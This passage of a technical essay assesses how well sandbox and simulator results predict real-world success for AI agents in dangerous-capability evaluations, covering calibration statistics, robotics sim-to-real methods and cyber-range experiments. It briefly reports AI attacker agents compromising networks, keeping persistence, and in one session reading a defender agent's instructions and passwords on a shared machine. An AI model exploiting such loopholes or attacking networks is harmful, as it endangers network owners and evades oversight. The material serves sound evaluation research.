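where r lists the residuals at the observed points and Σ is their prior covariance. As with the wiffle ball, the winning θ is the one with the most probable residuals, and a different covariance function can favour a different θ. For the simple machine, θ = 0.533 leaves a low hump that never exceeds 0.12 over the observed range, while the true value leaves a curve that falls to −0.43. A prior centred on zero prefers the hump.

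The guarantee for prediction also requires the observations to fill the region. Real networks differ in size, patching, staffing, software and much else. Ten such features with only two levels each make 1,024 combinations, so a few dozen authorised tests would leave most of them untested. A network can fall within the tested range on every feature and still be unlike any network in the data.

### Repairs and what they assume

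One repair is L₂ calibration, proposed by Tuo and Wu, which redefines the "true" θ as the value that minimises the squared gap between simulator and reality, averaged over the region. With this definition, more data do determine θ. The definition suits a tuning parameter, which has no meaning outside the simulator. But when the simulator is wrong, the best-fitting value of a physical parameter can differ from its physical value, as it does for the simple machine, where Li and Xiong calculate a best fit of 0.566.

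Plumlee proposed a related repair in 2017, which Woody, Ghaffari and Hund (2019), in *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors*, describe. His prior allows only discrepancies that are orthogonal to the simulator's gradient in θ, meaning that

∫ δ(x) · ∂η(x, θ)/∂θ dx = 0.

The gradient measures how the output changes when θ changes slightly. Under the constraint, δ can't reproduce the effect of a small change in θ, which removes the confounding. For the simple machine the gradient is x, so the condition is ∫ δ(x) x dx = 0. Solving it for θ gives the least-squares slope, 0.566 again. The true discrepancy is negative at every positive x, so it violates the condition. The discrepancy from a missing defender probably would too, since leaving one out looks much like setting the detection rate too low.

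Woody and colleagues themselves drop δ from the fit. They update the prior π(θ) with a loss function l(y, θ), such as the squared gap between the data and the simulator, to get a Gibbs posterior:

p(θ | y) ∝ exp(−w l(y, θ)) π(θ).

The number w controls how strongly the data count. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood and w is 1, this is ordinary Bayesian inference, and a smaller w gives a wider posterior. To choose w, the analyst specifies plausible forms of the discrepancy, generates many artificial datasets from them, and adjusts w until the method's 95% intervals contain the target value about 95% of the time. With a squared loss, the estimate for the simple machine would still approach 0.566, but a well-chosen w could keep the interval wide enough to include 0.65. The coverage holds only if the real discrepancy resembles the assumed ones. Woody and colleagues acknowledge this and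 note that every calibration method needs some assumption about the form of the discrepancy to estimate its parameters accurately.

Li and Xiong's 2022 method shows how much such an assumption can help. It divides the gap at any θ into an intrinsic part, which would remain at the true θ, and a part proportional to the error in θ. The analyst has to state the average of the intrinsic part in advance. Li and Xiong try the method on a computed example from Plumlee, in which a ball falls through air for one second and the simulator omits air resistance. True gravity is 10, and the best fit is 7.41. Knowing more about air resistance improves this estimate without any new data. Assuming that the intrinsic discrepancy averages zero over the whole second gives 7.76. Assuming that it averages zero over the first half-second, when the ball is slow, gives 8.94. Supplying the correct average gives 10.

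In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, Li and Xiong (2026; a different Li) add a term for curved effects of θ. In their first simulated example, the mean squared error in θ under Kennedy and O'Hagan's method rises from 0.24 with 11 observations to 0.29 with 61, while the new method's error stays at about 0.0001. The new method also predicts better than L₂ calibration outside the fitted range, and they report accurate predictions for real mirrors at temperatures far above those in the fitting data.

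The simulated result is too accurate to have come from the observations alone. The noise variance is 0.01, so an analyst who already knew the discrepancy exactly and estimated θ by least squares from the 11 points would have a mean squared error of about 0.0026, roughly 25 times the reported one. The true θ is at the exact centre of the prior range, which favours any method whose estimates drift towards the centre. The intrinsic discrepancy also averages exactly zero, which is the method's default assumption. The mirrors are better evidence, but they are only one physical system.

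A more promising approach, when possible, is to observe a second quantity that known physics ties to the first. *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (Spitieris and Steinsland, 2022) uses blood pressure and blood flow, which are linked by a differential equation, and recovers the true parameters in tests on simulated data from a more complex model than the one being fitted. The discrepancy term applies only to pressure, so the flow data help constrain the parameters. This approach doesn't carry over to simulating how a security team responds to an intruder, because nobody has a comparable equation for that.

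### Defended networks and stronger models

Woody and colleagues distinguish interpolative prediction, within conditions that the data cover, from extrapolative prediction, where nobody has data to check the model. Engineers often build simulators to extrapolate, and so do the evaluators who build cyber ranges.

O'Hagan's second example shows how badly extrapolation can go. An object in a hot medium warms up and then cools as the medium cools. Its temperature peaks at 12.17 at time 2.24. He fits a slightly wrong simulator, without a discrepancy term, to 91 observations from the warming phase, before time 1. The fit estimates a peak of 19.4, with a standard deviation of 1.55, at time 5.0. Observations up to time 2 bring the estimated peak down to 14.75, but the standard deviation falls to 0.38, so the true peak is more standard deviations from the estimate than before. The estimate comes close,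 at 11.85, only when the data extend past the peak.

Now suppose that all the authorised tests took place on networks without active defenders, and the claim concerns defended ones. The evaluators' range can include a simulated defender, and with it the agent succeeds 60% of the time. On undefended networks they have established that the discrepancy is −10 points. To use that figure for defended networks, they need the correlation between the two discrepancies. With a prior mean of zero and a prior standard deviation of 25 points for each, the predictions are:

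| Assumed correlation | Predicted success on defended networks | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 51% | 11 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 22 |
| 0 | 60% | 25 |

Every observation comes from an undefended network, so the data give no reason to prefer one row over another, or to support the prior mean of zero for defended networks. If human defenders catch most of what the simulated defender misses, the true discrepancy might be −50. If the range has no simulated defender, δ must include the whole effect of defence, which none of the observations measure.

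A new model more capable than its predecessors raises the same problem along another axis. Suppose three earlier models succeeded 20%, 40% and 60% of the time in the range and 10%, 25% and 40% of the time on real networks, giving discrepancies of −10, −15 and −20 points. A new model scores 95% in the range. Continuing the trend gives a discrepancy of about −29 points and a real success rate of 66%. Modelling the discrepancy as a Gaussian process with mean zero and a short correlation length gives a real success rate close to 95%. The gap might also close because the new model can get past defences that stopped the older ones. Three old models can't settle which of these is right. Once a model scores 100%, the range can't measure how much stronger it is than the last one, so evaluators can't tell how far they are extrapolating.

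### Is a poor discrepancy term better than none?

Defenders of the standard method can accept nearly all of this and still argue that a crude discrepancy term is better than none. O'Hagan recalls that he and Kennedy originally justified the term as a way to acknowledge additional uncertainty and guard against overfitting θ.

The reply is correct for interpolation. The simple machine's predictions at x = 1.5 improve with more data if the model includes the discrepancy term, and stay biased if it doesn't.

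Results for the parameter itself are mixed. The vague prior gives an estimate of 0.533, which is further from the true value of 0.65 than the 0.566 obtained by ignoring discrepancy, although its wider posterior makes the error less misleading. In the first example from the 2026 comparisons, Kennedy and O'Hagan's method has less than half the mean squared error of L₂ calibration, which also estimates θ by best fit. In another example, when the simulator is only mildly nonlinear, the error of Kennedy and O'Hagan's method is about 50% larger than that of L₂ calibration (0.0119 against 0.0080).

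Outside the range of the data, the discrepancy term barely improves the central estimate. At x = 20 the fitted simulator gives 10.7 with the term and 11.3 without it, both far above the true value of 6.5. Any real benefit must come from the wider interval, and O'Hagan warns that even this may be too narrow. The usual Gaussian process prior has the same variance everywhere, while the simple machine's losses keep growing with effort. An analyst who judged the likely size of δ from residuals of 0.12 within the data would greatly underestimate the error of 4.2 at x = 20.

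Likewise, adding a discrepancy with mean zero and a standard deviation of 25 points to a sandbox result leaves the range's success rate as the best guess, with roughly 49 points of uncertainty on either side. Those who defend this approach are partly right, because it is more honest than reporting sampling error alone, but the 49 points are an assumption and evaluators should label them as one. Evaluators can also improve on a mean of zero, as Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan did by assuming that losses grow with effort. The absence of defenders in the range pulls the mean below zero and weak elicitation pushes it up, but experts have to judge how far to move it.

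## Interval guarantees from pairing simulated and real trials

When the deployment quantity is an average success rate over a class of networks, evaluators need to know only the average discrepancy, not how it varies from one network to the next. Roboticists often want such an average too, but can run a robot arm thousands of times in simulation and only a few dozen times on real hardware. They have developed methods that give an interval for the real average without a prior for the discrepancy function.

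If evaluators repeated all the trials many times and computed a 95% interval this way each time, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true average. This guarantee holds for small samples and for any distribution of scores between 0 and 1, but it rests on other assumptions that differ by method.

### An assumed limit on the gap

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, use only simulated trials. They treat the simulator as a source of independent random runs and put an upper bound on the chance of an unwanted event, such as a robot falling over. In a dangerous capability evaluation, the unwanted event is a successful attack. Let q_sim be its rate in the sandbox and q_real its rate in reality. If k of n sandbox runs succeed, the upper bound on q_sim is the highest rate at which the probability of k or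 fewer successes is at least δ, the permitted error. For 0 successes in 12 runs and δ = 5%, the bound is 0.22.

To get from there to reality, the user assumes a number α such that

q_real ≤ q_sim + α,

and adds α to the sandbox bound. With α = 0.10, a result of 0 out of 12 gives an upper bound of 0.32 on the real success rate.

Leaving α out becomes a bigger problem as the number of sandbox runs grows, because more runs bring the bound closer to the sandbox success rate, not the real one. Suppose an agent succeeds 15% of the time in the sandbox and 25% of the time in reality. With 12 runs, the 95% upper bound without α falls below 25% only if every run fails, which happens 14% of the time. With 100 runs, it falls below 25% whenever 17 or fewer succeed, which happens about 76% of the time.

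Vincent and colleagues also correct for selection. A developer might test 20 versions of a safeguard, compute a 95% bound for each, and release the version with the lowest bound. In the worst case, where all 20 versions are equally good and the lowest bound is lowest only by chance, that bound holds only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. To restore 95%, each of the 20 bounds has to hold with probability 99.74%.

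Vincent and colleagues tested the method by creating a known gap between two simulations of a four-legged robot, changing how widely its starting position varied. The bound held at least as often as guaranteed whenever the gap was no larger than α, the assumed maximum. Because the test used only simulations, it confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show how to choose α for a real system, which Vincent and colleagues acknowledge may be hard. The guarantee doesn't apply if α is smaller than the true gap.

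### Estimating the gap from paired trials

A few real trials can replace the assumption about the simulator's accuracy. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) show how to combine a small number of true measurements with many predictions from a machine-learning system to get a valid confidence interval. Astronomers, for instance, may have a few galaxies that people have classified by eye and far more that only a computer vision model has classified. The interval is valid however accurate the predictions are, but better predictions make it narrower.

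*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) replaces the machine-learning system with a simulator. Its method, SureSim, starts with a random sample of real environments from the class that the claim is about. The evaluators build a simulated copy of each environment and run the robot in every copy. They then pick n of the real environments at random and run the robot in those too, which gives n paired trials, each with the same task run once in the simulator and once in reality.

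The simplest version of the estimate keeps the n pairs apart from N further simulated runs:

estimate = (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ) + (1/N) Σ fⱼ.

Yᵢ is the real score in pair i, fᵢ is the simulated score in the same pair, and the fⱼ are the scores from the extra simulated runs. The second term is the simulator's average, which may be badly wrong. The first term, called the rectifier, is the simulator's average error across the pairs. Adding it cancels the simulator's bias, so the estimate is correct on average, however bad the simulator is.

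Its squared standard error is

Var(Y − f)/n + Var(f)/N.

Extra simulated runs shrink only the second term. Because the first term remains, the method gives a narrower interval than n real trials alone only if Y − f varies less than Y does.

#### Thirty pairs and a thousand extra runs

Suppose an agent's real success rate is 30%, and evaluators have 30 paired trials and 1,000 extra sandbox runs. Each trial ends in success or failure, so the difference Y − f is −1 when the agent succeeds only in the sandbox, +1 when it succeeds only in reality, and 0 when the two agree. The table shows what the sandbox adds in four hypothetical cases.

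| Case | Succeeds only in sandbox | Succeeds only in reality | Sandbox success rate | Var(Y − f) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Close match | 5% | 5% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.060 |
| B. Right average, unrelated outcomes | 21% | 21% | 30% | 0.42 | 0.119 |
| C. Easy sandbox | 32% | 2% | 60% | 0.25 | 0.093 |
| D. Easy sandbox, errors all one way | 30% | 0% | 60% | 0.21 | 0.085 |

The 30 real trials alone would give a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7/30) = 0.084. In case A, the sandbox lowers the error to 0.060, which would otherwise take about 59 real trials. In case C, it raises the error to 0.093, so the evaluators would have done better using only the 30 real results.

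The predictability of the gap between sandbox and reality matters more than its size. Case B is the worst of the four even though its average gap is zero. Its sandbox has the right success rate, but the result on one network doesn't help predict the result on its real counterpart, so subtracting it only adds noise. A simulator with a large but constant gap does much better. If evaluators score attacks by the fraction of steps completed, and the agent always gets exactly 0.3 further in the sandbox than in reality, then Y − f never varies and a single pair is enough to determine the correction. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error falls from 0.046 with 30 real trials alone to 0.008 when the simulated trials are added.

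Pass-or-fail scores weaken this conclusion. A 30-point gap between two success rates means that at least 30% of pairs disagree, so Var(Y − f) is at least 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The variance of the real outcomes is also 0.21, so even case D gains nothing. Evaluators who want to use an easy sandbox this way therefore have good reason to record how far each attack got.

Evaluators could also rescue case C by giving the sandbox less weight. Multiplying every sandbox score by about 0.4 before putting it into the formula would lower the standard error to 0.075, but evaluators would have to know the best weight beforehand. Estimating the weight from the same small set of pairs is called the control variates method. When Badithela and colleagues tried it on artificial data, its intervals missed the true average too often in the cases where they looked most precise. A user cannot tell when this is happening.

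#### Results on a real robot arm

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them on a plate or in a box. They used 60 paired trials and 90% intervals. The main version of SureSim pools all the runs into one calculation, which uses the data more efficiently than the two-part formula. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a benchmark for fine robot manipulation, uses the two-part formula.

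| Test | Average score, real / simulated | Correlation within pairs | Var(Y) | Var(Y − f) | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller trained on one object | 0.25 / 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| General-purpose robot model | 0.83 / 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| Same model, easier starting positions | 0.98 / 0.93 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

The first and third tests have almost the same average gap, about five or six points, but opposite results. In the third, the robot succeeded in nearly all real trials, and the few simulated failures didn't match the few real ones.

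The gains are modest even when the method works. In the first test, 700 extra simulated runs narrowed the interval from 0.187 to 0.16. For the general-purpose model, resampling the simulated runs 50,000 times instead of 5,000 brought almost no further benefit, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 pairs. To achieve these gains, the team used the same random seed on both sides of a pair and averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different starting positions to represent each real run.

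The experiment also broke the method's assumption that the extra simulated objects come from the same population as the real ones. The real ones were about 120 items, mostly toy kitchen objects, while the extra ones came from online libraries of 3D models. In the second test, the simulated robot averaged 0.820 on the paired objects and 0.772 on the extra ones. The two-part formula would include that difference in its estimate of real performance, giving 0.777 when the measured average was 0.825. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that a proper test would need a large library of real objects with matching 3D models, which doesn't exist yet.

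Pairs can also provide a weaker kind of evidence. *REALM* (Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues, 2025) reports a strong correlation in average task progress from nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated robot trials. This is good reason to trust a simulator's ranking of robots or tasks. But the correlation doesn't give an interval for any one robot, and averages can match well when individual trials don't, as in case B.

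### Betting on real outcomes

SureSim requires a simulated copy of each real test site, and sometimes nobody can build one. The method in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) doesn't require this pairing and uses the simulators only to decide how to bet on real trials.

For every candidate value μ of the real success rate, the evaluator opens an imaginary account with a balance of 1. Before each real trial they choose a stake λ, and afterwards they multiply the balance by

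1 + λ(y − μ),

where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A positive stake is a bet on success and a negative stake is a bet on failure. If μ is the true rate, y − μ averages zero and the balance has no tendency to grow, whatever stake the evaluator chose beforehand. A theorem of Jean Ville's from 1939 then says that the balance has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The evaluator strikes out every candidate whose balance reaches 20, and the 95% interval covers those that remain.

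The evaluator sets the stakes from a bank of simulators, each summarised by the mean and variance of its scores. A weighted average over the bank gives a predicted mean m and variance v, and the stake against candidate μ is

λ = κ(m − μ) / (v + (m − μ)²),

where κ, at most 1, controls how boldly to bet. A cap on the stake keeps the balance above zero. After each real trial, the simulators that fitted the outcome best gain weight.

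Suppose the bank holds one simulator with a success rate of 10%, so m = 0.1 and v = 0.09, and κ is 1. Against the candidate μ = 0.5, the stake is −0.4/0.25 = −1.6. Each real failure then multiplies the balance by 1.8, and each success multiplies it by 0.2. If the true rate were 50%, the average multiplier would be (1.8 + 0.2)/2 = 1, so the balance would not grow on average. Six failures in a row raise it from 1 to about 34, which rules out a real success rate of 50%.

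If the simulator's success rate is instead 90%, the stake becomes +1.6, and each failure cuts the balance to a fifth. The candidate 0.5 stays in the interval, and with only this simulator in the bank, no run of failures could bring the upper end below 0.9. The interval is uselessly wide but still valid, because simulated results affect only the size and direction of the bets, and only real outcomes can change a balance. The guarantee therefore holds with any simulator. A bad simulator wastes real trials, but it doesn't make the bound false, as a bad choice of α does in the method of Vincent and colleagues.

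Evaluators can also check the interval after every trial and stop whenever they like, because Ville's theorem applies to the balance across all trials at once. The ordinary calculation for 12 runs assumes they fixed that number in advance.

#### How much narrower the intervals are

Chen and Weng tested the method on artificial data and on records of real robots, including a walking humanoid and a four-legged robot that had to stay upright against a swinging steel ball. Across these tests, their intervals were on average 51.6% narrower than those of nine other methods. They were 32% narrower with 30 or fewer real trials, and 10% narrower with 10 or fewer.

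SureSim was not one of the nine methods. It needs paired trials, so it could run only on the humanoid task, where Betting again gave narrower intervals. Chen and Weng say SureSim does best when the gap is constant across trials, the same condition that separates the good and bad cases above. When they deliberately filled the bank with biased simulators, the average improvement fell to 22.9%, with a spread of 60 points either way, so the biased bank probably made the intervals wider in some cases.

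Most of the "simulators" in these experiments were textbook probability distributions with a range of means and variances, up to 756 in one bank, rather than simulations of the robots. Only the humanoid test included a physics simulation, in three versions, and its results were about as good as those from the larger artificial banks. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, an earlier paper by Chen, Mahboob and Weng, likewise used distributions unrelated to the robot to estimate a real arm's placement accuracy, and did better than averaging the real results.

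When a cyber evaluation's outcomes are pass or fail, the success rate determines the variance, so a bank of simulators amounts to a list of guesses at the success rate. Anyone can write down 1%, 2%, 3% and so on without building a sandbox. Making the bank large adds little to the loss, since Chen and Weng's bound on the loss from not knowing the best simulator grows only with the logarithm of the number of simulators. A good cyber range would improve the initial bets, but it would probably contribute little after a few dozen real trials.

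The number of real trials limits how low the upper bound can go, however good the simulator is. When every real trial fails, the largest permitted bet multiplies the balance by 1/(1 − μ) each time. After 12 failures, the balance has reached 20 only for candidate success rates above 0.22, so the upper bound is no lower than it would have been without simulators. Showing at 95% confidence that the real success rate is below 1% takes 299 consecutive failures in real trials. SureSim has the same limitation. Thirty pairs in perfect agreement are still compatible with an agent that fails in simulation but succeeds in reality on up to 9.5% of networks.

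### Bounding the gap at every point

Control engineers also use a simulation-gap function, which sets a separate upper bound on the gap for each system state and command. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) measures the gap on a dense grid of states and commands, fits a function that lies above all the measurements, and adds a margin to cover the space between grid points. The margin depends on a Lipschitz constant, which is a limit on how fast the gap can change between points. For a small wheeled robot, the fitted function peaks at 0.11 and the margin is about 0.2, so the margin makes up most of the bound.

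Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, extend the idea to simulators with random noise. To show why this was needed, they report that a controller designed with the earlier, noise-free bound crashed in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs.

Both papers use a detailed simulator as the "real" system, so their bounds measure how far a simple model is from a better one. A computer network also has no useful Lipschitz constant, because a single patch can stop an attack completely.

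### From robot arms to real networks

SureSim and betting both assume that evaluators draw their real trials at random from the target class. Evaluators testing a robot arm can pick objects at random from a shelf, but to test attacks on company networks they would need permission from each company they picked, and many would refuse. Suppose 10% agree, and the agent succeeds against 20% of their networks and 45% of the rest. The true rate for the class is 42.5%, but more trials on the volunteers will narrow the interval around 20%. Without an assumption about the companies that refused, even a perfect measurement on the volunteers shows only that the rate for the class is between 2% and 92%.

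SureSim requires the sandbox runs to be representative too. A thousand extra runs on cyber ranges with planted flaws would only estimate the agent's success rate on ranges of that kind, so SureSim would need copies of a thousand randomly chosen company networks. Nobody would have to attack the original networks, but their owners would have to hand over detailed plans of them. Betting doesn't require representative sandbox runs, but it gives less information from the sandbox.

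An average over networks may also be the wrong quantity, because attackers can try many targets and need only one to be weak. Even if evaluators managed to collect the 299 failures needed to show that an agent succeeds on less than 1% of networks, its success rate could still be 0.9%, and it would then almost certainly get into at least one of a thousand networks.

Some dangers can't be tested with real trials at all. For example, no ethical experiment could measure how often an AI system helps someone start an epidemic. Robotics has a milder version of this problem, because a new controller must be shown to be safe before anyone may run it on the real machine. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, solve it with records from an older controller that is already running safely. For each recorded action, they divide the new controller's probability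 of taking it by the old controller's. They multiply these ratios over a run to get that run's weight, then use the weighted average of the recorded harm to estimate how much harm the new controller would do. A betting test turns this estimate into an upper bound. They use the simulator only to train the new controller, so its accuracy doesn't affect the guarantee.

The weights work only if the old controller sometimes does what the new one would do. If an AI assistant has never attacked a network, its logs contain no attacks to reweight. The two systems also have to behave very similarly. If the new one is 1.1 times as likely as the old one to take each action in a run of 100 steps, that run gets a weight of about 13,800, and a handful of such runs would dominate the estimate. Tangri and Calliess therefore penalise the new controller during training for diverging far from the old one. Developers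 who want a more capable model can't restrict it much in this way.

Their treatment of repeated tests is easier to apply here. If a developer accepts a 5% chance of error each time it clears a new model, the chance that it will clear a dangerous one at some point grows with each model. In the simplest schedule they describe, the first test gets half of the total permitted error, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth, and so on. The shares never add up to more than the total, however many models follow. Later tests need more evidence because their shares are smaller.

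Each interval also applies to only one fixed agent, so evaluators would have to rerun the paired trials for every new model or better scaffold, and in cyber evaluations these trials are the expensive part.

The methods are easier to use between a simpler simulator and a more realistic one, for example with 1,000 simple ranges and costly, defended versions of 30 of them. Evaluators control both sides, so they can legally sample at random, build exact copies and repeat the exercise for each new model. Badithela and colleagues ran a test of this kind with two versions of a robot simulator that differed in lighting. The correlation within pairs was 0.97, and the variance of the difference was a twentieth of the variance of the scores. Ranges with and without human defenders would surely match less well. Extending the resulting interval from defended ranges to real networks would still require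 an assumed α.

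## Experiments that change one feature of the test environment

Evaluators can measure parts of the gap between a sandbox and real networks without attacking a real network. They run the same agent on the same tasks twice and change one feature of the sandbox in between, such as whether anyone defends it. Let η₀ be the agent's success rate in the original sandbox, η₁ its rate after one change meant to add realism, η₂ its rate after a second, and so on up to ηₖ. If ζ is the real success rate, then

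ζ − η₀ = (η₁ − η₀) + (η₂ − η₁) + … + (ηₖ − ηₖ₋₁) + (ζ − ηₖ).

The left-hand side is the discrepancy. Evaluators can estimate every bracket except the last from ordinary sandbox runs. The last bracket covers the features that nobody changed and any change that was itself unrealistic. If evaluators add a defender far better than real ones, η₁ will be too low and the last bracket must offset the error. An experiment can therefore measure the effect of a change precisely without making the sandbox more realistic.

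### Adding a defender

AISI lists active defenders among the features missing from its own ranges. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* tests their effect by running an attacking agent, built on Claude Opus 4.6, against the same networks with and without AI agents defending them. The defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0 and 55%.

The clearest comparison used two networks on an open-source platform and capped each session at 60 minutes. The attacker scored by collecting flags, secret strings planted on the machines as proof of access.

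| Network | No defender | One machine defended | Every machine defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The paper's introduction describes both networks as going from 100% to 0%, but on the larger one the undefended attacker had found only two thirds of the flags. The last column covers eight set-ups (two arrangements of defenders and two defender models on each network). The paper gives only one result for each set-up, but all eight are zero, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

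It is less clear that a real security team would have the same effect. On the larger network, the defenders got their zeros by blocking traffic until every server was unreachable. The scoring did not penalise this, but few companies would accept it. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) does penalise defenders for the machines they disable. In that study, the defender that limited the attacker most also had the highest average defence cost.

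Two larger scenarios came from CYBER RANGES, a company that builds exercises for armed forces and governments. These sessions had no time limit, and the measure of success was how many machines the attacker fully controlled. The defender had a plan of the network, administrator passwords for every machine, access to the monitoring system and a 30-minute head start.

| Scenario | Defender | Length | Machines taken |
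|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | None | 5 h 4 min | 6 of 13 |
| Enterprise | None | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| Enterprise | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 |
| Enterprise | alias2-mini, a smaller model | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| Military | None | about 48 h over several sessions | 16, some outside the original 15 |
| Military | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 |
| Military | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 |

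The paper reports a 45% fall in compromised hosts on the enterprise scenario, from 11 to 6. The 55% in the headline seems to be the same result, since 6 is 55% of 11. But one of the two undefended sessions also ended with 6 compromised hosts, after some workstations crashed, so a single defended session can't show that the defender caused the fall. The headline range also leaves out the smaller model's failure on this scenario and every session with only one machine defended, in which the attacker took at least 60% of the flags.

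In the military scenario, Opus 4.6 detected the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later, which is decent evidence that this defender worked. The smaller model put its firewall rules on its own machine and watched the wrong part of the network, but the attacker still made no progress. The paper attributes this to strong passwords and limits on login attempts that were already part of the range. The same protections were present in the undefended sessions, two of which ended with only three machines taken, so the attacker's zero against the smaller model is very weak evidence about defenders.

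All nine authors work for companies with a stake in the result. Six are at Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software and alias2-mini, and three are at CYBER RANGES. The paper declares no competing interests. It acknowledges that the attackers were noisy even though they were told to be stealthy, so the experiments probably overstate how easily defenders detect an intruder.

Adding a component can also add a loophole. In one session, the attacker read the defender's instructions, including passwords, because the two agents shared a machine. The loophole existed only because of how the team had set up the experiment, so they moved the agents to separate machines.

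#### Security controls on 128 tasks

A larger experiment gives a better idea of how much such an effect varies between agents. *CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave five agents access to machines that were already compromised and tested whether they could keep that access through restarts and password changes. The agents attempted the same 128 tasks both with the systems' built-in security controls off and with them on. Each agent had three attempts per task and passed if any attempt succeeded. The last column below shows the results on the log-odds scale.

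| Agent | Controls off | Controls on | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.6% | 13.3% | −27.3 | −1.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 40.6% | 10.9% | −29.7 | −1.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 34.4% | 10.2% | −24.2 | −1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33.6% | 8.6% | −25.0 | −1.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 18.8% | 5.5% | −13.3 | −1.4 |

The largest effect is more than twice the smallest in percentage points, but all five are the same in log-odds to within sampling error. This suggests that evaluators could apply the average log-odds shift of about −1.6 to a sixth agent without repeating the experiment.

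A constant-ratio rule fits just as well, since each agent keeps between 26% and 33% of its original success rate with the controls on. For a stronger agent that succeeds 90% of the time with the controls off, the log-odds rule predicts 65% with them on, and the constant-ratio rule predicts 26%. No agent in the experiment scored above 41%, so we can't tell from the data which is right. Both predictions could also be too low. Chen and colleagues observed that agents mostly repeated blocked commands with small variations, and a stronger agent might look for another route instead.

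These controls are fixed rules, such as a check that software carries a valid signature. They don't detect intruders and respond to them, so the result doesn't show how the missing human defenders would have affected the outcome.

### Replacing simulated people with real ones

In the defended ranges, a language model plays the security team, and nobody has compared it with a human team on the same network. Researchers have made that kind of comparison for the simulated customers in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks in which a language model plays the customer and the agent under test handles the request. Two research groups replaced the simulated customer with people and kept the agent, the tasks and the grading the same.

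*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, now an old model, as the agent on 18 retail tasks. The agent succeeded 50.0% of the time with simulated customers and 45.2% of the time with participants in the United States. This gap of about 5 points averages over errors in opposite directions. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On moderately difficult tasks, it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation and 39.0% with people. The discrepancy δ(x) is thus about +31 points for the hardest tasks and −21 for the moderately difficult ones, so subtracting the average gap from the simulated success rate would make the estimate for the hardest tasks worse.

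Some of this pattern is probably an artefact. The team defined a task's difficulty by how often the agent succeeded in five simulated runs, then used the same success rates as the simulator's prediction. If the agent's true simulated success rate on a task is 20%, it fails all five runs about a third of the time, and the task is then counted as having a rate of zero. The agent would tend to do better on such a task in any new set of runs, with people or with the simulator. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since an agent with a true rate of 31% would fail all five runs only 16% of the time. But there were only three tasks at each level, and 11 of the 18 changed level when the team asked the simulated customers to be less polite. A second set of simulated runs, made after the team sorted the tasks, would have separated the effect of luck from a real difference between the simulator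 and people.

The error also depended on the customer. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulator's average estimate was therefore about right for the first group and almost 11 points too high for the second. Seshadri and colleagues also calculated a calibration error, the average absolute gap across the six difficulty levels, which was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second.

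*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, with 451 people, 165 tasks and 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Most general-purpose simulators gave a higher rate, up to 77.8%, apparently because they are too cooperative. They tend to give all the details at once and rarely show impatience. Four models trained to imitate users or human behaviour gave rates below 63.6%, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to trouble following the task instructions, not to greater realism. The measured success rate can therefore be too high or too low, depending on which simulator evaluators choose.

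Zhou and colleagues also measured a baseline that the first study lacks, by collecting three separate batches of human conversations and comparing them with one another. The calibration error was 8.1 points between batches of people and 9.6 points with GPT-4o as the simulated customer. Calibration error is an average of absolute gaps, so chance differences raise it above zero even when there is no discrepancy. Part of the 11.7 and 20.3 points in the smaller study is presumably noise of this kind.

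Making the simulated customer more lifelike can backfire. Zhou and colleagues wrote new instructions for GPT-5-mini based on how their human participants had behaved. On 50 tasks, some of its habits moved closer to those of people, but its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. Similarly, a simulated defender that writes convincing incident reports might not give a better estimate of how often attacks succeed. The human data in these comparisons is also limited, because the participants were paid to play customers with scripted problems.

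### Raising the token budget

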